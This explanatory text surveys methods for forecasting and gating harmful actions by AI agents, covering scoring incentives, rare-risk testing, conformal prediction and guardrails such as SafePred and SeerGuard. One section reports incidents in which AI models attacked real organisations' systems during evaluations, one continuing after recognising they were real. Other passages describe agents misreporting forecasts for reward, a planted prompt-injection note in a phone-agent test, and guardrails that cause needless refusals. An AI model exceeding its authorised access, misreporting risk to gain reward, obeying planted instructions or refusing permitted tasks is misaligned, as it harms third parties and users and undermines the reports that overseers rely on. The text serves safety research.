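*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Earlier forecasts put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind can't make a profit, the company picks solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.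 The lie leaves the company with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), they proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all actions alike can fully restore the incentive to forecast honestly.

Scoring can encourage false forecasts only if the scores influence the forecaster. For a language model, this happens only when a developer trains it on its scores or selects the best-scoring model from several. Developers do use such scores in training. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses decision markets to train software agents, and warns that always choosing the action with the best forecast may encourage misleading forecasts.

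### Remedies and their costs

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly the best policy only if every action keeps some chance of being chosen. Let φ_k be the probability that the agent takes action k, q_k its forecast of harm for that action, and y_k the outcome. When the agent takes action k, its penalty is the usual squared error divided by φ_k. The expected penalty is then

Σ_k φ_k × (1/φ_k) × E[(q_k − y_k)²] = Σ_k E[(q_k − y_k)²].

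The probabilities cancel, so the agent can't improve its score by changing which action is more likely. Suppose it now takes the option with the lower forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. The honest report has an expected penalty of 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18, and the false report has an expected penalty of 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) extends this idea to markets. Forecasters don't need to know the exact probability of each action, but they must trust that none of these probabilities is zero.

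That trust requires the user to let the agent delete the photos in 1% of cases, which raises the chance of harm from 20% to 20.8%. With a loss of $10,000, the extra damage averages $78 per decision, 39 times the cost of a question. Letting the agent delete the photos less often reduces the damage but makes the scores less reliable. At 1 in 10,000, the agent almost never receives a score for the worse option, and when it does, the penalty is multiplied by 10,000. The user also has a good reason to break the promise whenever the draw selects deletion. Running the worse option in a sandbox would avoid the damage, but this works only if the harm would be visible there.

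Another remedy is to ask for a recommendation instead of probabilities and reward the agent according to the result. Chen and colleagues show that this works without random choices for many kinds of preferences, including those of a user who wants the highest expected value. If the agent loses $10,000 for each harm, it loses $2,000 on average by recommending "old-runs" and $9,800 by recommending the photos, so it recommends "old-runs". But the user gets no probability to compare with a threshold or check for calibration. The developer also has to assign a dollar value to every harm that matters and wait until the harm becomes visible.

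*Beyond Self-Resolution* lists three other approaches. One is compensation rules, which Craig Boutilier proposed for forecasters that have their own reasons to prefer one of the actions. Under these rules, an agent that earns a reward for finishing a task would receive the same reward if its forecast led the user to stop it. This removes its reason to understate the risk, but the developer must know how much the agent would have gained by continuing. In Boutilier's model the predicted event doesn't depend on the action, so his rules alone don't solve the problem with the photos.

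The developer can also score the agent on a substitute outcome that is visible whichever action the agent takes. For example, the agent could forecast whether another copy of each directory exists, and someone could check this before any deletion. These checks take little effort and also cover blocked actions. However, a directory without another copy may be worthless, so a good score on these forecasts doesn't establish that the agent can forecast harm.

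The remaining approach has two forecasters compete, scoring each on its own accuracy minus the other's. If one steers the user towards an outcome that is easy to predict, both become more accurate by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage. The forecasters must have similar knowledge and not cooperate, and cooperation may be difficult to prevent if both are copies of the same model.

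## Rare harms, unfamiliar situations and distant outcomes

Developers can score and correct an agent's forecasts only against observed outcomes. In an open-ended environment, those outcomes are a poor sample of what comes next, because nobody can list the possible outcomes beforehand, conditions change while the agent is in use, and the worst harms are so rare that most tests contain none.

### How many clean trials a small risk needs

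If each deletion has a risk p of causing harm and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no harm can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 harmless deletions, the risk could still be as high as 3%. To confirm that it is below 1 in 5,000, the threshold for deleting "old-runs" without asking, the tester needs about 15,000 harmless deletions in a row. If one deletion causes harm, the tester needs about 23,700 deletions in total.

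A safe agent can easily fail this test. An agent with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 deletions without causing harm. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a true risk of about 1 in 290,000.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, and infers that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would complete 37% of such tests without a failure, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles. The paper also warns that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and the test result would then no longer apply. Similarly, 15,000 deletions on the disks of ten employees are weak evidence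 about an eleventh employee who organises files differently.

Testing safeguards separately can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a harmful deletion goes ahead only if two checks both miss it. If each check misses 1 in 71 harmful deletions and their misses are independent, both miss about 1 in 5,000. The tester can confirm each check's miss rate by running it on about 210 harmful test cases and finding no misses. However, two checks that run on similar language models may share a blind spot. If that blind spot covers 1% of harmful deletions, at least 1% will get past both checks.

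### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume it will happen, partly because powerful AI itself creates new situations.

One cause is that training data become outdated. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used language models to turn daily news articles into questions about the events they report. Their benchmark, Daily Oracle, had 31,510 questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, the average accuracy of the models they tested fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options. The table shows the results for two of the models, with the end date of their training data in brackets.

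| Model | Type of question | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024) | True or false | 81.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024) | Four options | 76.9% | 74.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 (April 2023) | True or false | 69.7% | 60.4% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4 (April 2023) | Four options | 70.6% | 66.8% | 51.6% |

These figures overstate the loss of forecasting skill. A model may remember events from before its training cutoff, so the early scores partly measure memory. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, which helped lower one model's score to 36% on true-or-false questions. In autumn 2024, they changed the models that wrote the questions, which may have affected the scores for the last few months.

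Missing facts explain only part of the decline. When two of the models could read older news articles, their accuracy often improved but still fell over the years. Most models did worse on recent questions even when they received the article containing the answer, although accuracy could reach about 90%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models' internal representations of language and the world had become outdated. The models they tested are old, and current forecasting systems search more thoroughly, so the decline may now be smaller.

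A change in how common harm is can also spoil an agent's calibration, even if the agent recognises danger as well as before. If harmful and harmless cases each still look the same, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Suppose a detector is calibrated on disks where 5% of deletions are harmful, and it gives a deletion a 40% risk. At a company where only 0.5% of deletions are harmful, the same evidence justifies a forecast of about 6%. If the detector were instead calibrated where the rate is 0.5% and used where it is 5%, a forecast of 0.1% should rise to about 1%. But someone must first notice that the base rate has changed, which can take thousands of outcomes when harms are rare.

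### Confidence outside the training environment

An agent that is well calibrated on one kind of task may be poorly calibrated on another. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that web search makes agents systematically overconfident because the results are noisy. Agents' confidence was closer to their accuracy when they used tools that run code, which give definite feedback. A developer who measures calibration only on coding tasks could therefore underestimate how overconfident the agent is when it researches, for example, whether a backup service will survive.

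Some developers train a separate model to predict from an agent's recorded steps whether the agent will succeed. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such a predictor stays calibrated on some new agents but not others, even within a single benchmark.

Updating the same agent can cause similar problems. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can change an agent's patterns of reasoning and tool use. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) notes that confidence estimators rely on these patterns, and that how well the estimators work after such a change is an open question. 15,000 clean trials with one version of an agent don't establish the risk of the next version.

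*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a general calibrator trained on records from many kinds of task. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks outside its training data, it had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared. This suggests that varied training data helps calibration, though not necessarily discrimination.

### Conformal prediction

A developer can also control the share of harms a guardrail misses without trusting the agent's probabilities. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, treats the probabilities as mere scores and uses past cases to set a cutoff. To miss at most a share α of harmful deletions, the developer collects n harmful deletions, sorts their risk scores from lowest to highest and calculates

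k = α(n + 1), rounded down.

The guardrail then flags every deletion whose score is at least as high as the k-th lowest score among the recorded harms. With 99 recorded harms and α = 5%, k is 5. The guardrail misses a new harmful deletion only if its score is among the five lowest of the 100 scores, counting the 99 recorded ones and the new one. If the new score is equally likely to take any position in the order, the chance of a miss is 5%.

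The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Bad scores don't invalidate the guarantee, but they cause more false alarms.

Suppose 0.2% of all deletions are harmful and the guardrail misses 5% of these. Missed harms then make up 0.01% of all deletions. If the guardrail flags no more than half of all deletions, the risk among unflagged deletions is at most 0.02%, which is just low enough for the agent to proceed without asking. For a miss rate of 1%, the developer needs at least 99 recorded harms. With fewer, the guardrail has to flag everything. At a harm rate of 0.2%, collecting 99 harms takes about 50,000 deletions.

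New users or a new version of the agent can break exchangeability. The guarantee is also an average over all harmful deletions, so a guardrail with a 5% miss rate could miss every harmful deletion of an unfamiliar kind.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021 that doesn't need exchangeability. It adjusts the permitted miss rate after each harmful deletion:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t).

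Here miss_t is 1 if the guardrail missed the harm and 0 if it caught it, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.95 percentage points, so the guardrail flags more. Each catch raises it by 0.05 points. If the permitted rate starts at 5%, the actual miss rate over T harmful deletions differs from 5% by at most 96/T, whatever order the cases come in. This bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 harmful deletions and about one point after 10,000.

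That is too long to wait if an agent's first miss destroys a thesis. The adaptive rule also requires feedback soon after each deletion on whether it was harmful, but a user may not discover a loss for a year.

### Calibration without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses to make the forecasts fail. To do this, the forecaster has to choose its forecasts partly at random. If it followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could make the event happen after every forecast below 50% and prevent it after every forecast of 50% or more. Each forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

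A simple version of the method uses a list of permitted forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, the forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts. A positive total means the event has happened more often than forecast. The total for 0% can't be negative, and the total for 100% can't be positive. So either some forecast has a total of zero, and the forecaster announces it, or there are two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive total and the higher with a negative one.

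If those neighbours are 20% and 30%, the forecaster picks one at random, choosing 20% with a probability proportional to the size of the total for 30%, and vice versa. The expected effects on the two totals then nearly cancel, whether or not the event happens. The forecaster can make the long-run calibration error as small as it likes by using a fine enough list of probabilities.

The method uses only the record of earlier forecasts and outcomes, with no information about the event itself, so it would work equally well for deletions or elections. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about always forecasting the base rate. If every second deletion is harmful, a forecaster that always gives a 50% chance of harm is calibrated, even though one that had noticed the pattern could give 0% for the harmless deletions and 100% for the harmful ones. A good calibration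 record is therefore not evidence that an agent understands what it is deleting.

Foster and Vohra's result also has little practical use for small risks. The list would need about 10,000 permitted forecasts to distinguish 0.01% from 0.02%, and the forecasts are calibrated only in the long run.

### A bound on the true risk

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to limit the risk even though nobody knows which description of the world, or theory, is true. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. The updated value is its posterior probability.

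Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the others' lower estimates may outweigh the correct one. If it takes the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the risk, but a single far-fetched theory can block every action. The researchers therefore take the highest estimate among the plausible theories. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all more probable theories.

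| Theory about "old-runs" | Posterior probability | Chance that deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned test output | 90% | 0.01% |
| A colleague sometimes uses it | 9% | 0.1% |
| Only copy of published results | 1% | 30% |

In this example, the average risk is 0.32%. With α = 0.2, only the first theory counts as plausible, and the agent deletes the directory without asking. With α = 0.05, the second theory also counts, and the bound is 0.1%. With α = 0.005, all three count, and the bound is 30%.

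The true theory describes how the data arise, so its posterior probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, the true theory stays in the plausible set with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as it is in the set, the highest risk estimate there can't be below the true risk. This guarantee holds even when conditions change over time. But if the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005, so the set will include many unlikely theories.

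Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps, in which a reward above a certain level counts as an explosion and ends the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories, so the guarantee had little practical benefit.

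Even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many explosions when it permitted steps with a risk of up to 10%. If every step carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%.

The main objection is that this works only if the true theory is among those considered. The game had 1,024 possible settings, and the true one was always on the list. Nobody has a list like that for a personal computer. If a court has ordered the user to keep "old-runs" and no theory includes court orders, more data about file dates won't reveal the risk.

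Bengio and colleagues reply that if the data are independent and conditions don't change, probability concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. However, the theory that best predicts file listings can still be wrong about harm. They suggest that future guardrails might use partial explanations, like a person's cautious account of what could go wrong, so that no theory has to describe everything, but they list this as an open problem.

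Two related proposals add safety margins. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail called Scientist AI that estimates the probability of harm from another system's actions. Its estimates are undefined for scenarios with effectively zero probability, so the guardrail can reject questions about them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. Developers are supposed to set this limit low to allow for estimation errors, which requires knowing how large those errors can be.

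### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of powerful AI to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices must. They propose combining a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

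If the world model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, an n-step plan that passes the proof is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. To guarantee a risk below 1 in 5,000 over 50 steps, ε must be no more than about 4 in a million.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers used formal proofs to rule out software design faults, but the proofs didn't cover the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

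Dickson also doubts that anyone will soon model harm to people precisely. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell. He thinks predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. A commenter replies that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a machine can produce certain known pathogens.

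Dalrymple and colleagues answer such objections by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument doesn't help with ordinary agents, which can do harm, such as destroying a user's thesis, without an accurate world model.

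*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that the world model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature stays below 50. In the full-disk example, a sound model could treat every file without a confirmed second copy as valuable. The agent would then never delete the only copy of a file without asking, but it would have to ask about many worthless files, much like Bengio and colleagues' guardrail at low values of α.

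The same article proposes monitoring the system while it is in use and switching to a cautious backup controller when observations depart from the model's predictions. This can work for a car that drifts off its predicted path, but not for a deletion if the first sign of an error is the lost file.

One commenter on the article considers it absurd to claim that models can be both sound and informative enough to be useful here. Another asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. The critics mostly accept formal proofs for closed, well-understood systems but question whether the method can be extended to open-ended ones, and no working example of that exists yet.

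### A false belief about the environment

An agent can cause harm by misjudging its environment, even if its prediction would be correct in the environment it assumes it is in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were told that the test environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

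According to Anthropic, the models first took the real systems to be part of the exercise, then differed in how they reacted to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system but didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026, and never reconsidered. An internal research model decided late in its run that its target was real and stopped.

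Mythos 5 had identified the consequences correctly but misjudged whether the system was real. If an action is certain to cause harm on a real system and can't cause any in a simulation, its risk equals the probability that the system is real. To get below a threshold of 0.02%, the agent would have to be more than 99.98% sure that it was in a simulation, and an unexpected date is far too weak as evidence for that. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the system was real and carried on.

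Anthropic warns that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so the research model's decision to stop doesn't establish that newer models are safer. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that the company reviewed. A random sample of 15,000 of these runs would have had about a 50% chance of containing none of them.

### Distant outcomes and AI progress

Accurate short-term forecasts are weak evidence of accurate long-term ones. If 4% of backup services close each year and the rate stays the same, a service has a 34% chance of closing within ten years. If the rate doubles to 8% after three years, the chance is 51%. The two cases are identical for the first three years, so a forecaster's record from those years can't show whether it would have foreseen the change.

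Researchers rarely study forecasts over several decades because they would have to wait too long for the outcomes. One study of 25-year forecasts had encouraging results, but the forecasters were people. In principle, a researcher could test an AI system by removing all its knowledge of modern events and asking it to forecast them, but this is difficult.

Even skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its shorter-term questions were known. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups expected less progress in AI and more improvement in climate technology than actually occurred.

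The institute also slightly underestimated how quickly AI forecasting would improve. In October 2025, it extrapolated that language models would match superforecasters on its own test around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, it announced that they probably had, four months before the central estimate but well within the interval.

One explanation is that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a single mistake about the overall pace makes many forecasts wrong. Suppose 20 events each have a 5% chance, and all of them happen if a particular breakthrough occurs and none happen otherwise. There is then a 5% chance that all 20 happen, whereas if they were independent, the chance would be practically zero. If this explanation is right, the forecasters have made one large error, and their future forecasts may be better.

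Another explanation is that the forecasters' usual method, adjusting a base rate slightly for current circumstances, doesn't suit AI. Reasoning from a broad principle may work better. One such principle is scaling laws, the regular gains that come from larger models and more computing power. The evidence so far is inconclusive, but a problem with the method seems more likely than a single error about the pace, because forecasters could have corrected such an error after the first few surprises, yet their forecasts stayed too low.

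Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid AI progress doesn't seem to help. According to experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply. The same weakness can affect long-term risk forecasts that don't mention AI. For example, an agent estimating how long an online backup will stay secure must also predict how good AI systems will become at breaking into it.

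## Using a predicted risk to allow, change or stop an action

A correct forecast prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. Developers use forecasts either as advice, which the agent can ignore, or as a gate, which blocks a risky action until the agent revises it. Tests of both have given mixed results, partly because an agent can respond badly even to a correct warning.

### One action at the gate

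Suppose the agent with the full disk proposes deleting "old-runs", and a gate checks every command before it runs. The gate sends the command, the recent steps and the safety policies to a predictor. The predictor forecasts that the directory will disappear, finds no sign of another copy, and reports a violation of the policy against deleting the only copy of a file. A fixed rule turns this into a risk score of 0.8. The score is above the limit of 0.7, so the gate blocks the command before it changes anything on the disk and returns the explanation to the agent.

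The agent now proposes copying the directory to an external disk. The gate checks this as a new action because a revision can introduce new risks. The copy scores 0.1 and runs. When the agent proposes the deletion again, the history given to the predictor includes the copy. The deletion now scores 0.3 and goes ahead.

If the forecast were only advice, the agent would receive it only on request, and it could delete the directory whatever the answer.

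The developer of a gate has to decide what happens when the agent runs out of permitted revisions, and when the predictor returns an error instead of a forecast. Letting actions through after an error gives no protection while the predictor is down, but blocking them means a faulty predictor stops all work. The developer must also find a suitable limit by testing, because a limit of 0.7 on a severity score has no fixed relation to the 0.02% probability threshold for deleting without asking.

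### SafePred sends the agent back to revise

SafePred, the guardrail by Chen and colleagues, is a gate of this kind for agents that operate a desktop computer or a web browser. It is meant to catch harms that appear late. In one example, an agent setting up a Python project changes the system-wide Python version. The project runs, so a check of the current screen finds nothing wrong. But the change breaks other programs that need the old version, and the user may have to reinstall the system.

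To find such harms, SafePred's predictor writes a single description of how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it creates an irreversible obstacle. It doesn't simulate the following steps one by one. A language model extracts the safety policies from documents beforehand and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues add one general policy that every action must serve the user's task. With this policy, SafePred also catches an agent that keeps repeating a useless click.

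When an action is blocked, the agent receives an explanation of the risk and suggested alternatives, then revises its plan for the rest of the task. In one case, the predictor forecast that an agent running a script with administrator rights would enter a made-up password, which could end up in a log. After revising its plan, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user.

The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-4o. OS-Harm consists of tasks on a desktop computer, and WASP tests web agents against prompt injection. HarmonyGuard also checks actions against written policies and gives feedback, but it doesn't predict consequences.

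| Guardrail | OS-Harm: policies followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: policies followed | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety reminder | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, which is unusual for a guardrail. There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks, and without a guardrail the agent broke a policy in just three of them. SafePred and the safety reminder both prevented all three violations, but with the reminder the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks instead of ten.

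The totals in Chen and colleagues' paper imply that SafePred completed 11 of the 44 tasks with long-term risks (25%), one more than without a guardrail. The paper lists 35% for these tasks, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks. Most of the improvement came from the tasks with short-term risks, where completions doubled from 12 to 24 out of 56.

SafePred correctly labelled 90.6% of recorded steps as safe or unsafe, only slightly more than HarmonyGuard's 89.5%. The two differ far more in completed tasks, so much of SafePred's advantage probably comes from the feedback the agent gets after a block rather than from better detection.

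On OS-Harm, SafePred raised the average token use per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled the running time. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for prediction by training a small model on about 1,400 forecasts from larger models. With the small model as the predictor, the agent followed the policies in 94% of tasks and completed 23%, so the gain in completed tasks almost disappeared. The training forecasts came from OS-Harm, so these results may overstate how well the small model would work elsewhere.

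### SeerGuard ends the task

A wrong tap on a phone can immediately send money or delete a message. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for phone agents with two checks. The first reads the user's instruction and rejects openly malicious requests. The second looks at the screen and each proposed action, describes in words the screen the action would lead to, and labels the action safe or unsafe with a short reason. An unsafe label ends the task without giving the agent a chance to revise the action.

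Both checks use one model, which Yu and colleagues trained on 148,000 examples. Recordings of dangerous phone use are scarce, so the team combined ordinary phone sessions with general safety texts, a few risky operations collected by hand and invented examples for 100 popular apps. In one test, the agent opened a note with a planted instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. The base model without this training let the agent open the trading app, while the trained model identified that the instruction did not come from the user and stopped the agent.

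The main test has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Yu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one score:

safety-utility score = ω × share of high-risk tasks refused + (1 − ω) × share of low-risk tasks completed.

With ω = 0.8, the score of an agent running on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 0.191 to 0.596. Readers can calculate the rates behind the published scores because these cover several values of ω and a companion score covers the two kinds of error.

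| Agent | High-risk tasks refused | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 43% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with SeerGuard | 66% | 13% | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 49% | 37% | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 69% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 46% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with SeerGuard | 79% | 16% | 69% | 26% |

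SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks that agents carried out by at least about two thirds. It also cut the share of harmless tasks that the two stronger models completed by roughly a quarter. With equal weights (ω = 0.5), GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.703 to 0.668, so whether SeerGuard helps this agent depends on the weight given to safety.

High-risk tasks make up 60% of the test but are much rarer in ordinary use. If one task in 1,000 were high-risk and the rates for GPT-5.1 carried over, SeerGuard would prevent about one harmful completion in every 4,000 tasks and refuse about 850 additional harmless tasks. Using SeerGuard would then be worthwhile only if the harm were more than 850 times as bad as a needless refusal.

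Most of the improvement for Qwen3-VL-8B came from adding the checks rather than training the model that performs them. The score was already 0.554 with the untrained base model as the guard. Training the guard mainly reduced needless refusals, from 29% to 17% of low-risk tasks.

A separate comparison shows that a model that predicts phone screens better doesn't necessarily recognise more unsafe runs. MobileWorld, trained from the same base model to predict phone screens, answered 71.4% of questions about the next screen correctly, slightly more than the base model's 70.2%. But it recognised 51% of the unsafe runs, compared with the base model's 64%. SeerGuard's model, trained on both tasks, answered 76.2% of the questions correctly and recognised 79.4% of the unsafe runs.

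SeerGuard's action check takes about 1.7 seconds per step. The average task with Qwen3-VL-8B still became shorter, from 3.49 minutes to 3.35, because the guardrail ended some tasks early. However, stopping a task partway can cause problems, for example if the agent has moved only half of a user's files.

### Three related designs

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to forecast how a run will continue and to judge whether it is safe. Training rewards forecasts for matching the real continuation and for helping the model reach the right judgement. On LPS-Bench, one of several benchmarks used, the attack success rate (the paper's measure of unsafe outcomes) was 84.2% without a guardrail, 21.1% with a version trained without forecasting, and 7.5% with the full model. When the model was given the true continuation instead of a forecast, the rate was still 5.3%, so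 most of the remaining failures seem to come from judging the continuation rather than predicting it.

Rewarding forecasts for being useful also mattered. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded forecasts only for resembling the real continuation, the attack success rate rose to 19.5%, and agents completed 35% of harmless tasks on another benchmark instead of 68%.

*SafeMCP* (2026) adds control over the agent's tools. According to Zhao and colleagues, it predicts future risks, removes tools that could lead to harm and intervenes immediately when necessary. For example, if a guardrail removes the delete command, the agent can't propose using it, so there is no such proposal to block.

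*DreamGuard* (2026) uses a compact numerical summary of the run instead of written descriptions of future states. It updates this summary at each step and uses it to estimate the immediate hazard of the proposed action and the risk built up so far. This could help when steps that look harmless individually are dangerous together.

### Advice and gating compared

Testing a complete guardrail doesn't show whether its predictions caused the improvement, so Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with predictions used as a gate. They used four models, each as both agent and predictor. The household tasks came from IS-Bench and the digital office tasks from HarnessAudit. HarnessAudit gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well an agent stays within its permitted tools, files and information flows, and one for how much of the task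 it completes.

| Model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

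The gate raised the safety score of all four models on office tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less work. Advice raised the score for two models and lowered it for the other two. Results differed on household tasks. The next table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Model | None | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
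| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Only Gemini benefited from the gate here, although it had gained least on the office tasks.

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra never requested a forecast in the household tasks, yet its result fell by 5.5 percentage points when advice was available, so something other than the forecasts must have caused the drop, perhaps chance or the altered instructions. On the office tasks, three sets of runs with Qwen3.5-27B and no predictions had safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so gains of two or three points are weak evidence. The gate's gains of 8.3 points for Qwen and 10.1 for GLM are more convincing.

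Using another model as the predictor did not improve the results for Qwen. With Gemini 3.7 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor, the gate raised Qwen's safety score by 2.7 or 3.7 points, less than when Qwen checked its own actions. Advice lowered the score by five to six points with either predictor.

Gating increased average token use on the office tasks from about 135,000 per task to 850,000, or 6.3 times as much, and roughly tripled it on the household tasks. Each check sends the history and policies to the predictor again, and each revision requires another check.

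When consulting the predictor was optional, agents did so in 25% to 47% of office tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. On the office tasks, consulting it led agents to change their action around nine times in ten, but Zhao and colleagues recorded a correction from unsafe to safe in only 0% to 20% of the relevant cases.

### Warnings about later steps

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by giving predictors the beginning of a recorded run and asking whether a particular action would be risky. The action was either the proposed one or a later one, up to five steps ahead in the office tasks and two in the household tasks. For several models, recall fell sharply for actions after the first, but accuracy stayed fairly stable because many of the actions were harmless. The predictors also became worse at naming the policy the agent would break.

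A gate is more reliable for immediate harms than for the delayed ones that predictive guardrails are supposed to catch. Supplying the full safety policies improved recall in some cases. Neither simulating every step nor jumping straight to the later step was consistently better.

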